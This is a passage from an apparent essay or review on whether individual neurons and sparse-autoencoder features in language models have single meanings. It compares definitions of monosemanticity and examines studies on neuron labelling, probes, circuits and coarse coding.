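The paper argues that only two requirements, refined versions of the last two criteria, determine whether a unit is monosemantic. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and breaking the unit down further must not improve the explanation at its intended level of detail. The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence of a single meaning (presumably coherent inputs and reliable detection) or describe properties that make a unit easier for people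 to understand (presumably a short description).

### Four test cases

Four example neurons show where the criteria conflict. One responds to knives, forks and spoons, and another to dice and poetry (both from Gurnee and colleagues). A third responds to the word "bank" in either sense. The fourth, a broadly tuned unit from Hinton's square, is on whenever the dot lies within 0.2 of a certain point.

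The causal criteria depend on what later layers do with a neuron's activation, so we need to make assumptions about that. Suppose that later layers use the cutlery neuron to predict words about meals, and the dice-and-poetry neuron to predict gambling terms in some texts and rhymes in others. They use the "bank" neuron to repeat the word later in the text and, together with the context, to determine its meaning. Suppose also that the position unit has the same effect on later units wherever the dot is in its circle.

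| Criterion | Cutlery | Dice and poetry | "bank" | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent inputs | Passes | Fails | Passes by form, fails by meaning | Passes |
| Reliable detection | Passes for "cutlery" | Passes only for "dice or poetry" | Passes for the word, fails for "lender" | Passes for the region |
| Short description | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Single causal role | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
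| No gain from splitting | Depends on the grain | Fails | Passes | Passes |

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) uses something like the detection criterion, since it defines a monosemantic unit as one whose activation reliably corresponds to a specific semantic pattern. But detection scores can't separate the cutlery neuron from the dice-and-poetry neuron. Precision is the share of a neuron's activations that a label covers, recall is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron, and the F1 score combines them:

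F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If dice and poetry are equally common, the label "dice" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.67. If the three kinds of cutlery are equally common, the label "forks" has a precision of 1/3 and an F1 score of 0.5. The cutlery neuron therefore scores lower, although only it has an obvious single label. With the labels "cutlery" and "dice or poetry", both neurons score 1. Gurnee and colleagues note that low precision with high recall can mean either that a neuron is polysemantic or that it represents something more general than the label.

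A high score can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. The test compared paper titles with randomly chosen words, which rarely come from section titles, so the neuron's response to section titles barely lowered its score.

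The causal criterion has to consider what later layers do with a neuron's output, or it will not exclude any neuron. Each time a neuron in an MLP layer is active, it adds a multiple of the same list of numbers to the model's running list, so judged by that addition alone, every neuron has a single causal role. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The two kinds of text never occur together, so the model can use information about which kind it is processing to distinguish the two features. We could hardly explain what such a neuron does without mentioning both.

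Later layers also need context to settle the sense of "bank", but the model can use the word's occurrence before the sense is settled, for example to repeat the word. We assumed no such use for "dice or poetry". If a model used the occurrence of "bank" only to choose between lenders and riversides, the two neurons would be alike on the causal criteria.

Whether the cutlery neuron's meaning needs to be split into spoons, forks and knives depends on how specific a prediction we want to explain. Suppose its activation is 3 for spoons, 2 for forks and 1 for knives, and a later neuron that predicts "soup" turns on only when that activation is above 2.5. "Cutlery" is enough to explain why the model expects a meal, but not why it expects soup.

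### The trouble with "or"

"Cats or car fronts" may be an exact label for a neuron that responds to both. But if such a label counts as a single meaning, every neuron has one, because we can always join its triggers with "or". Philosophers of mind call a similar difficulty the disjunction problem. If horses usually cause a signal but cows on dark nights sometimes do too, the signal might mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it might mean "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right.

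In the Pythia family of language models, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active on French text. It also fires on French names in non-French text. We could call the activations on names errors, treat them as a second meaning, or look for a broader label such as "things associated with France".

The usual scores for labels don't help, because they don't count concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that a feature with five unrelated concepts can score as well as a feature with one, provided the explanation lists all five. Other measures do count concepts but need a list of them first. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a neuron's activation for its strongest feature by the sum of its positive activations for all features, and calls the neuron monosemantic if the result exceeds 0.999. The cutlery neuron scores 1 if our list contains "cutlery" and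 the neuron responds to no other feature on it. It scores 1/3 if the list instead contains knives, forks and spoons, and the neuron responds to them equally. This works in a toy model, whose designers chose the features, but in a language model, choosing the list already assumes an answer to whether the neuron has one meaning.

Requiring a neuron's triggers to be related would rule out "cats or car fronts" as a single meaning. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted if it responds to several things with a shared meaning, as the cutlery neuron does, and polysemantic if the things have no shared meaning. Researchers can cluster the model's activations on the texts that activate the neuron. A single clear cluster is evidence of one meaning, but several clusters could come from either kind of neuron, so someone has to judge whether the clusters share a meaning. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge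 that this judgment is currently subjective.

Some researchers hand this judgement to another network. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes a score that runs the images that activate a unit through a separate encoder and averages how similar the results are. The average then depends on what the encoder treats as similar. (The same paper proposes an alternative that needs neither an encoder nor concept labels.)

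Averaging similarity also confuses breadth with having several meanings. If a unit in Hinton's square responds to a circle of radius 0.2, two random points in its range are about 0.18 apart on average. If another unit responds to two separate circles of radius 0.02 whose centres are 0.3 apart, the average distance is only about 0.16, because half of the pairs of points come from the same small circle. The unit with two separate ranges therefore looks more coherent than the broad one. Clustering would avoid this mistake, but someone or something would still have to judge the clusters.

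A less subjective rule is to count a group of triggers as one concept if describing the group takes fewer bits than listing its members. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, each word takes about 10 bits. "Cutlery" therefore takes about 10 bits, while "knives, forks, spoons" takes about 30. "Dice or poetry" takes about 20 bits (ignoring "or"), the same as listing dice and poetry separately, so the rule doesn't count them as one concept.

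Inventing a word for "dice or poetry" saves space only if we need the word at least three times, because defining it takes 20 bits and each use takes another 10. This fits the survey in which Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that is reusable across contexts. If many neurons responded to dice and poetry together, we would have a reason to invent the word. The rule's weakness is that it depends on a vocabulary. English has the word "cutlery" because people often need it, and a network may need different groupings.

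Looking for the most compact description of the network's activations doesn't avoid this problem. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, report that autoencoders that rebuild activations accurately from few features often fail to learn monosemantic ones. This can happen when two concepts always occur together. If their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, two separate features need code values that add up to 2, while a single feature along the diagonal covers both concepts with a value of only 1.41.

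The remaining option is to look at a neuron's effects. Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour related to both. This requires more than a list of triggers, but it doesn't solve the disjunction problem. Forks and spoons are distinct concepts, so a cutlery neuron that affects what the model predicts about each would count as polysemantic. Barez and colleagues mention in their discussion that people see the concepts as unrelated, but they leave this out of their formal definition.

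*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* has a better answer because its criteria compare explanations instead of counting concepts. A neuron has more than one meaning if "dice" and "poetry" as separate variables explain the model's behaviour better than "dice or poetry" does. The cutlery neuron has one meaning if "cutlery" explains the behaviour as well as three separate variables would. A neuron can have a single meaning even if its triggers seem unrelated to us. For example, if a network's only task were to flag pictures of cats and cars, a neuron that responded to both could have the single meaning "flag this".

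Testing this requires interventions. When Gurnee and colleagues set the French neuron in the smallest Pythia model to zero, the model's prediction error rose by 8% on average on French text and barely changed on other text. This suggests that the neuron's role is specific to French. The largest model they studied has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest, and removing a French neuron from it raised the error by only 0.2%. An effect that small leaves more room for other, unnoticed roles. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a neuron may respond to something so rare that random samples of text won't reveal it.

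### Choosing the grain

If we count a neuron's meanings by explanations, the answer depends on how fine-grained the explanations are, and it isn't obvious how fine-grained they should be. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online. The small model's neuron has one meaning if we are studying how the model handles capitals, but it may have several if we are studying how it handles shouting.

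*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that we shouldn't expect one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. On this view, we should judge a division by how well it helps us understand, predict and change the network's behaviour. Two researchers could then disagree about whether a neuron has one meaning without either being wrong, because they are explaining different things.

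*Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* raises a more sceptical objection, that causal methods can't determine which variables we should use. We have to define the variables before we can test how they affect one another, and the formal method can neither supply the definitions nor show that they are right. "Dice or poetry" is a well-defined variable, so the method allows it.

The requirement that splitting a variable must not improve the explanation partly addresses this problem. We can start with a strange variable and replace it if splitting it lets us predict the effects of interventions better. But we can only compare variables that someone has thought of, and the comparison is fair only if we decide beforehand how detailed the explanation must be. Otherwise, we could make almost any neuron count as monosemantic by explaining its effects in less detail.

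### Unfamiliar concepts

A person who had never heard of mammals might think a neuron that responds to bats, whales and horses had three unrelated triggers. Researchers may be in the same position with neurons in language models. Barez and colleagues don't require a concept to have a natural description in human language, and they think networks may represent things for which people have no words. If so, triggers that seem unrelated may share a concept that the observer lacks.

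Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that make this more plausible. When they looked for a neuron that detects passive verbs, they found one that is active on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles in certain clauses. Another neuron responds to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, but the words that activate each one are clearly related.

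Still, the idea that a neuron has an unfamiliar meaning is useful only if we can test it. A shared property should predict new triggers, which "sleekness" failed to do for the cat-and-car neuron. Even if nobody can describe the property, researchers can raise the neuron's activation in texts that contain different triggers and check whether the effects have a common explanation. This is difficult because even "mammal" supports different predictions in a text about caves and a text about the sea. But if a proposed meaning neither predicts new triggers nor simplifies the explanation of the neuron's effects, we have no reason to prefer it to a list of triggers.

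### Ingredients rather than meanings

Another objection is that much of what researchers call "polysemanticity" is composition, in which the network builds specific concepts from simpler ones. The Eiffel Tower, for example, is a landmark, an iron structure and a place in Paris. A neuron for iron structures would respond to it, and also to railway bridges and the hulls of ships. These triggers might look unrelated, but the neuron represents the same property in all of them.

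This is true of some neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A model that also had a neuron for football could represent living female footballers without a neuron specific to them. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect particular kinds of athlete, but most of the candidates responded to anything connected with the sport. The one that seemed to detect hockey players turned out to look more like a neuron for Canada.

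Other neurons respond to phrases with no obvious shared ingredient. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to a great many such phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant").

Someone who browsed this neuron's top examples could easily mistake it for a neuron with one narrow meaning. When the researchers ran the neuron on 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 strongest activations were on German words that begin with "Schönhe". Top examples are therefore weak evidence that most neurons have a unifying theme.

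### Units without a meaning of their own

All of these criteria seem to presuppose that a unit can have a meaning. The most ambitious form of this assumption is the strong feature hypothesis, which is that a network's whole computation consists of features, each of which is a direction in activation space with a meaning that people can understand on its own. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for the part of the network that carries information and for what the information is about. This ambiguity makes it easy to identify one direction and then assume that it stands for one property.

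At least some concepts are represented as single directions in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues cite simple classifiers that can read many concepts, each from a single direction, and experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. But they also cite substantial evidence that not every concept works this way, including computations that depend on nonlinear transformations and features spread over several interacting groups of directions.

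Even if every feature were a direction, some might have meanings that we can't read from the input. A program that repeats a step ten times may use a variable to count the repetitions. The counter has a precise role, but we couldn't discover it from a list of the program's inputs. A neuron with a similar role could fail the tests for coherent inputs and a short description and still satisfy both causal criteria. It would have one meaning, but we would have to understand the computation to say what it was.

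More radically, a network may act on information without representing it in any one place. A chess program may prefer a move because it has searched thousands of continuations, but it may have no variable that represents this reason, only one that records its choice. Barez and colleagues mention a similar argument from 2024 that features may not always exist as explicit objects and may instead emerge from how a circuit works.

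These arguments are compatible with some neurons having a single meaning. The French neuron can have one even if much of the model's computation can't be described in terms of single meanings. But the arguments undermine the idea that a list of every monosemantic feature would be a complete account of a model. They also mean that a neuron that fails the test for one meaning may not have several either, because its activation might have no meaning apart from the larger computation it contributes to.

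## How well single labels fit when they are tested

Researchers can use a label to predict how a neuron will behave, so they can test the label without first agreeing on what counts as one meaning. In a full test, someone who knows only the label predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word in some text. The researchers compare these predictions with the real activations, then change the neuron's activation and check whether the model's output changes as the label implies.

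*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the first two steps for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron and then predicted the neuron's activations from the label. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of the 307,200 labels scored poorly, while over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. A low score doesn't show that a neuron has no good label, because people wrote better labels than GPT-4 did, and scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its labels.

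A high correlation between a label's predictions and a neuron's activations doesn't show that the neuron has only one trigger. Suppose a neuron's activations on five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the label predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The label misses the second trigger, but the correlation is still 0.875.

### Checking the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 labels chosen at random from those that scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them.

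Huang and colleagues found that, on average, 64% of the words that fit a label activated the neuron, and the label fit 50% of the words that activated the neuron. They call the first figure precision and the second recall, while Gurnee and colleagues reverse the terms because they treat the neuron as predicting the property. The average F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. One neuron labeled "color-related words" did not activate on "magenta". Another, labeled "days of the week", did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but did activate on a sentence about Philadelphia.

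The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the error affects the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If "2001" appears in one passage in a thousand, the chance of this is about 0.5%.

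The test counts any activation above zero, so a neuron with one strong trigger and a faint response to many other things would score badly even if its label described the strong trigger perfectly. But this strictness can't explain why a third of the words that fit the labels did not activate the neurons at all.

Huang and colleagues also carried out the third step. In one example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers give one neuron the activation it has when the year is 2000. If that neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The experiments used groups of neurons, sometimes from several consecutive layers. The researchers selected neurons by the scores of their labels about a concept such as numbers or locations, by how closely their activations tracked that concept, or at random. Groups selected by label did about as well as random groups on every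 concept except numbers. Groups selected by activation did much better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked a concept best accounted for 80% of the effect.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect. Some of the labels may still be right, because if a hundred neurons represent the year and we change one, the other ninety-nine still indicate the old year. But anyone editing a model needs to know what changing a neuron will do, and these labels did not provide that information.

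### Which properties have their own neuron

We can also start with a property and look for neurons that detect it. Gurnee and colleagues did this by training sparse probes, which are classifiers that can use at most k neurons to detect a property. If a probe with one neuron does about as well as a probe with many, the property is a candidate label for that neuron. They tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and varied k from 256 down to 1.

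Many properties of a whole text seemed to have a dedicated neuron, usually in the middle layers. Besides the French neuron, Gurnee and colleagues found one that responds to code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but this neuron activates on it only in Go.

Compound words were different. A model receives "social security" as two words, and the meaning of the phrase isn't obvious from either. Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that separated such phrases almost perfectly from phrases that shared one of their words, but these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, like the "prime factors" neuron described earlier. Three of them together identified "social security" almost perfectly. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 3 for "social security" and 5 for one other phrase, which is different for each neuron. The three activations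 add up to 9 for "social security" and only 5 for any of the other phrases, so the sum identifies "social security" even though no single neuron does.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given word, so features for these phrases never occur together and can share neurons with little interference. Properties such as "this text is French" affect almost every word and can occur alongside many other features, so they may work better with their own neurons. The evidence that sharing is concentrated in early layers is partly indirect. Based on toy models, neurons that share features should have large incoming weights and large negative constants, and Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mostly in the first quarter of the layers.

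Larger models used fewer neurons per property on average, but not for every property. Programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some simple text properties, in the category that includes capital letters and spaces, were most concentrated in the smallest models. So we can't assume that neurons become easier to label as models grow, and today's largest models are far bigger than any in this study.

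A label that fits a neuron's inputs may not explain what the neuron does. For example, OpenAI notes that a neuron that activates on full stops could make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or could help it count sentences. Gurnee and colleagues examined the output weights of neurons that always activate on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons make most capitalised words more likely and most lowercase words less likely. But they also raise the probability of "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that they help the model write web addresses.

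### Five labels instead of one

A neuron that doesn't fit one label can be given several. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, gave each neuron five. For each neuron, they sampled 1,000 passages from the top 1% of its activations and used a separate model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm sorted the passages into five clusters, and a language model wrote a label for each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating passages.

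The lower the average similarity between a neuron's five labels, the more polysemantic the neuron is judged to be. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, previously listed as possibly monosemantic, received labels that included quantities and indefinite articles. These two may be more similar than they seem, since "a" often means "one". In a small study, seven people labelled the clusters belonging to eight units and rated how well each unit's labels fit together. Their ratings broadly agreed with the automatic scores.

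To test a label, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten passages that fit it and compared them with 1,000 random passages. The score, known as the AUC, is the probability that a passage fitting the label activates the neuron more than a random passage does. A useless label should score about 0.5.

| Units | Earlier single label | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
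| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The single labels for GPT-2 XL come from Bills and colleagues, and the average PRISM label is no better. The last column, which Kopf and colleagues emphasise, gives PRISM an unfair advantage because it takes the best of five labels after testing all of them. Even if all five labels were useless, their scores would vary by chance because each is tested on only ten passages, and the best would average about 0.61. Chance alone can't explain the 0.85 for GPT-2 XL, so at least one of the five labels is usually good.

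But neither column shows whether five labels describe a neuron better than one. If a neuron has five triggers, each accurate label should cover only some of its activations, and we would want to know how many all five cover together. Huang and colleagues measured this kind of coverage when they checked how many of the words that activated a neuron fit its label. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that with a fixed number of clusters, the labels may miss some of a neuron's triggers, even the most important ones.

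The method could also find several meanings where there is only one. It clusters whole passages, so a neuron that responds to the same thing in recipes, contracts and sports reports might get three labels. But in one of Kopf and colleagues' examples, a feature that responds to expressions of time got five labels that all mention time and differ only in the context.

### A label for each range

PRISM looks only at strong activations. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose labelling different levels of activation. They used datasets of texts sorted into classes, such as news articles about world affairs, sports, business or science. They found that each unit's activations for a class formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and that the average often differed between classes. They assigned each class a range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of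 its average, which covers about 99% of the texts in that class.

To test the ranges, they tried to make a model worse at recognising one class without affecting the others. They set units to zero either for every text or only when the activation fell within the range for the target class. The table shows the resulting drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and texts | Whole unit: target | Whole unit: other classes | Range only: target | Range only: other classes |
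|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

Using ranges reduced accuracy on the target class by nearly as much, and on the other classes by less. It also did less damage to Llama's ability to predict ordinary text. Some of that benefit may come from setting fewer activations to zero. In Llama, the other classes still lost about half to two-thirds of their accuracy, so the ranges overlapped considerably.

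Haider and colleagues measured a lot of overlap between classes in Llama, although they describe such overlap as minimal. When they compared pairs of emotions, about 42% of the pairs overlapped by more than 75%, and only about 4% overlapped by less than 25%. BERT's classes were much more distinct, but they had trained BERT and GPT-2 further to recognise these classes, which would tend to push the classes apart. Llama had no such training.

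Even fairly distinct classes can share most of a range. Suppose the activations for two classes have the same spread and averages two standard deviations apart. The range for the first class then contains about 69% of the activations for the second. This share falls below 1% only when the averages are at least about five standard deviations apart.

Also, these units are coordinates of the running list that passes between layers, not MLP neurons. That list has no privileged basis, so we should expect most of its coordinates to mix several properties, and the results may not apply to the MLP neurons discussed so far.

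A neuron with a different label for each activation range can still have a single meaning if the ranges are parts of one scale. A thermometer has separate ranges for "cold", "mild" and "hot", but all of them are temperatures. If a neuron's activation rose steadily as texts became more commercial, sports, science and business articles might occupy different ranges, and "how commercial the text is" would be a single label for all three. Haider and colleagues give examples that might fit this description. In one Llama unit, typical science articles are near the middle of the science range, and articles near the top mix science with business, on topics such as subscription plans for wireless internet.

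If the order of the classes has no such explanation, the neuron has several labels, each weaker than an ordinary label. A range of activations can distinguish between known classes without detecting any of them. For example, if the label is "sports, when the activation is between 2 and 4", a recipe may well produce an activation of 3 and be mislabeled as sports. The datasets contain no recipes, so testing on them would never reveal this mistake.

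The model might use the ranges separately, with later neurons responding differently to each, as the imagined "soup" neuron did to different levels of the cutlery neuron's activation. Showing that a range has its own meaning would take evidence of such effects, and making a model worse at a classification task doesn't provide it.

### Neurons as parts of circuits

Other recent work suggests that neurons are more useful units than these results imply. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for how a model does a task. In their main task, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". To test a circuit, they set all the other units to their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right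 verb remained. Then they set only the circuit's units to their averages and measured again. A perfect circuit preserves the whole preference in the first test and none in the second.

Earlier studies concluded that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues argue that those studies used the wrong baseline, an MLP layer's output, in which the second set of weights has already mixed the neurons' contributions together. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

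A better way of choosing neurons closed the remaining gap. For each neuron, Arora and colleagues took the difference in its activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence and multiplied it by an estimate of how much each unit of activation affects the preference. If a neuron's activation is 2 higher for the plural and each unit adds 0.3 to the preference for "are", its contribution is 0.6. About 200 neurons with large contributions came close to passing both tests perfectly. An SAE circuit needs about as many features. An SAE also fails to reproduce part of the model's activations, a problem neurons don't have.

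Finding a small circuit doesn't show that its neurons have single meanings. A neuron could be essential for verb agreement and also respond to chess notation, which never appears in the test sentences because they all follow four simple templates.

Arora and colleagues' second experiment provides more evidence about labels. They asked a version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. They picked by hand 23 of these whose labels seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Increasing or reducing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

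The labels on these neurons therefore seem to be somewhat connected to what the neurons do. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the total, and Arora and colleagues chose them for their labels, so we can infer little from them about how well labels fit the other 234. Some of the chosen labels are also loose. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has the label "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston.

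Arora and colleagues tested a single neuron labeled as responding to the word "is" when it refers to state capitals. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about capitals. In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no neuron with this much influence, though they used an older model and replaced activations rather than scaling them. Arora and colleagues' result shows that one neuron can have a consistent and understandable role within a task. To know whether that is its only role, we would have to change its activation in texts unrelated to capitals.

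### Do learned features do better?

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find features that are easier to label than neurons. Minegishi and colleagues proposed using ambiguous words to test them. In a later study by Ait Hou and Hwa, 18% to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word did not distinguish between its senses, so the evidence from these words is mixed. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, object that existing tests, including Minegishi and colleagues' test, mainly check whether a feature is active and give too little weight to how strongly it is active.

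One simple test measures how much the most active units for different classes overlap. For each class in a dataset, it lists the 80 units with the highest average activation, then calculates what share of all the listed units appear on every list. For four parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B, the share was about 38% for the model's own units and about 18% for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,000 features. An SAE with 65,000 features had even less overlap on all five datasets.

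Some of the remaining overlap could come from units that are highly active on almost any text. Fereidouni and colleagues plot one SAE feature with activations between about 400 and 560 for all four kinds of news. It would appear on every list, but it might have a single, very general role unrelated to the topic.

The second measure compares the full distributions of activations for each class. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The table shows the averages for Gemma 2 2B.

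| Dataset | Model's own units | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of name | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAE features separate the classes better in every case, but a feature can separate classes well without having a single meaning. A neuron with activations near 1 for sports, 5 for business, 9 for science and 13 for world news would score close to 1, even though it responds to all four. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and suggest that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic. Under most of the definitions discussed earlier, it would count only if the four levels belonged to a common scale.

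The measure may also favour SAEs because their features are rarely active. A unit gets the maximum score of 1 if all of its activations come from one class, so some SAE features may get that score only because the few texts they fired on happened to belong to the same class.

The baseline is also a problem because the model's own "neurons" in this study, as in the work on ranges, are coordinates of the running list between layers. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of baseline can matter a great deal, and their MLP neurons did as well as SAE features on a different measure. So even if SAE features beat the coordinates of the running list, that doesn't show they are easier to label than MLP neurons.

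Of the four sets of units that Kopf and colleagues tested, the Gemma SAE features had the most similar labels, which suggests that they are the least polysemantic. But those labels were the worst at predicting activations, with an average score of 0.43. The low score may be partly an artefact of the test. In the formula as they write it, a tie between two passages counts against the label, and a feature that is rarely active will often have zero activation on both.

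Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether better separation makes a model easier to control. Their own method multiplies each activation by one minus the probability that it came from the target class. If an activation is three times as likely for sports as for the only other class, it has a 75% chance of coming from sports, so removing sports reduces it to a quarter of its value. In 38 of 40 comparisons, this method removed a class more selectively with SAE features than with the model's own units. But when they set the relevant features or units to zero, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40. If each feature stood for a single class, zeroing it should have removed that class without much effect on the others.

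## Whether coarse coding explains why neurons resist single labels

Replacing neurons with learned features has not reliably produced units that fit one label. Perhaps the mistake is to label units one at a time. Coarse coding suggests an argument for this view:

1. The units in large models are broadly tuned.
2. What a layer represents depends on which units are active together.
3. A label for one unit leaves out the others.
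4. So no single label gives the unit's meaning.

### Are neurons broadly tuned?

Coarse coding requires each unit to respond to a wide range of values of some property. A unit that is active most of the time might also count as "broadly tuned", but it doesn't necessarily meet this requirement. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes seven neurons in a language model that are apparently active on 79% to 91% of tokens, yet each has its own specialisation. One is active on words such as "and" and "also" in the middle of a clause and silent at clause boundaries. Another is active on ordinals, lists and parallel structures. The first may be active so often because most words are not at a clause boundary. A neuron that detects one common property is not part of a coarse code for that property. Hinton and colleagues point out that if a unit representing a single item would already be active about half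 the time, coarse coding can only make things worse.

Haider and colleagues listed the 30% of units in GPT-2 that were most active for each class in a dataset. For a dataset of film reviews with two classes, the lists shared more than 60% of their units, while two random lists would share about 30%. But both classes consist of film reviews, so units that respond to film reviews in general would appear on both lists.

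Other neurons are narrow, such as the French and Go neurons in the Pythia models. Arora and colleagues list a neuron for the word "hot" and its variants that perfectly separated examples in its class from other examples. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports neurons that are exclusive to one programming language, mostly in the top layers of Llama models. Neurons specific to C# and Java were hard to find, because these languages closely resemble several others. We would expect this under coarse coding, since similar items share units. However, C# and Java also have properties in common, such as their use of curly brackets, and a neuron for such a property could have an exact label.

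A neuron can also be narrowly tuned for one property and broadly tuned for another. The French neuron responds to French text on any subject, much as a unit for a vertical strip of Hinton's square responds to a dot at any height. So we can only say that some neurons are broadly tuned for some properties.

### Does the combination carry the meaning?

There is better evidence that what a layer represents depends on which units are active together. Three neurons in a Pythia model identified "social security" almost perfectly, although none could do so alone. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, probes on random neurons identified a word's sense 68.9% of the time. Of the seven neurons in *Darkness Visible*, six push the model's output in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.73. The seventh, which is active on dates, names and dollar signs, pushes in a nearly perpendicular direction.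 All seven are active together only when the text is structurally predictable and refers to something concrete.

The combination matters more in some cases than in others. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether a word's meaning breaks down into the features that are active for it. In one example, chosen for being unusually clean, a single feature seems to capture most of the word's core meaning. Usually more features are active, and some of them are hard to interpret as part of the meaning.

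One can accept that combinations of neurons matter without accepting coarse coding, because they also matter under superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* illustrates superposition with two imaginary neurons. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. If both are active, the input probably contains a car wheel. Hinton's units for sets of items work the same way, even though neither neuron here responds to a broad range of similar things.

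### Why the conclusion does not follow

A label for one unit does leave out the others, but all three premises can be true of a unit that has a good label. Suppose that 30 units represent the numbers from 0 to 999, with one unit for each digit in each place. The unit for a 7 in the tens place is on for 100 numbers, in ten separate stretches (70 to 79, 170 to 179, and so on). Identifying a number takes three units, and a label for one of them leaves out the other two, but "the tens digit is 7" is still exactly the right label for this unit.

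Real models have units rather like this. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and looked at features that respond to years. Some were active for years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. A feature for years ending in 3 is active over many separate ranges on a timeline, but it still has one meaning.

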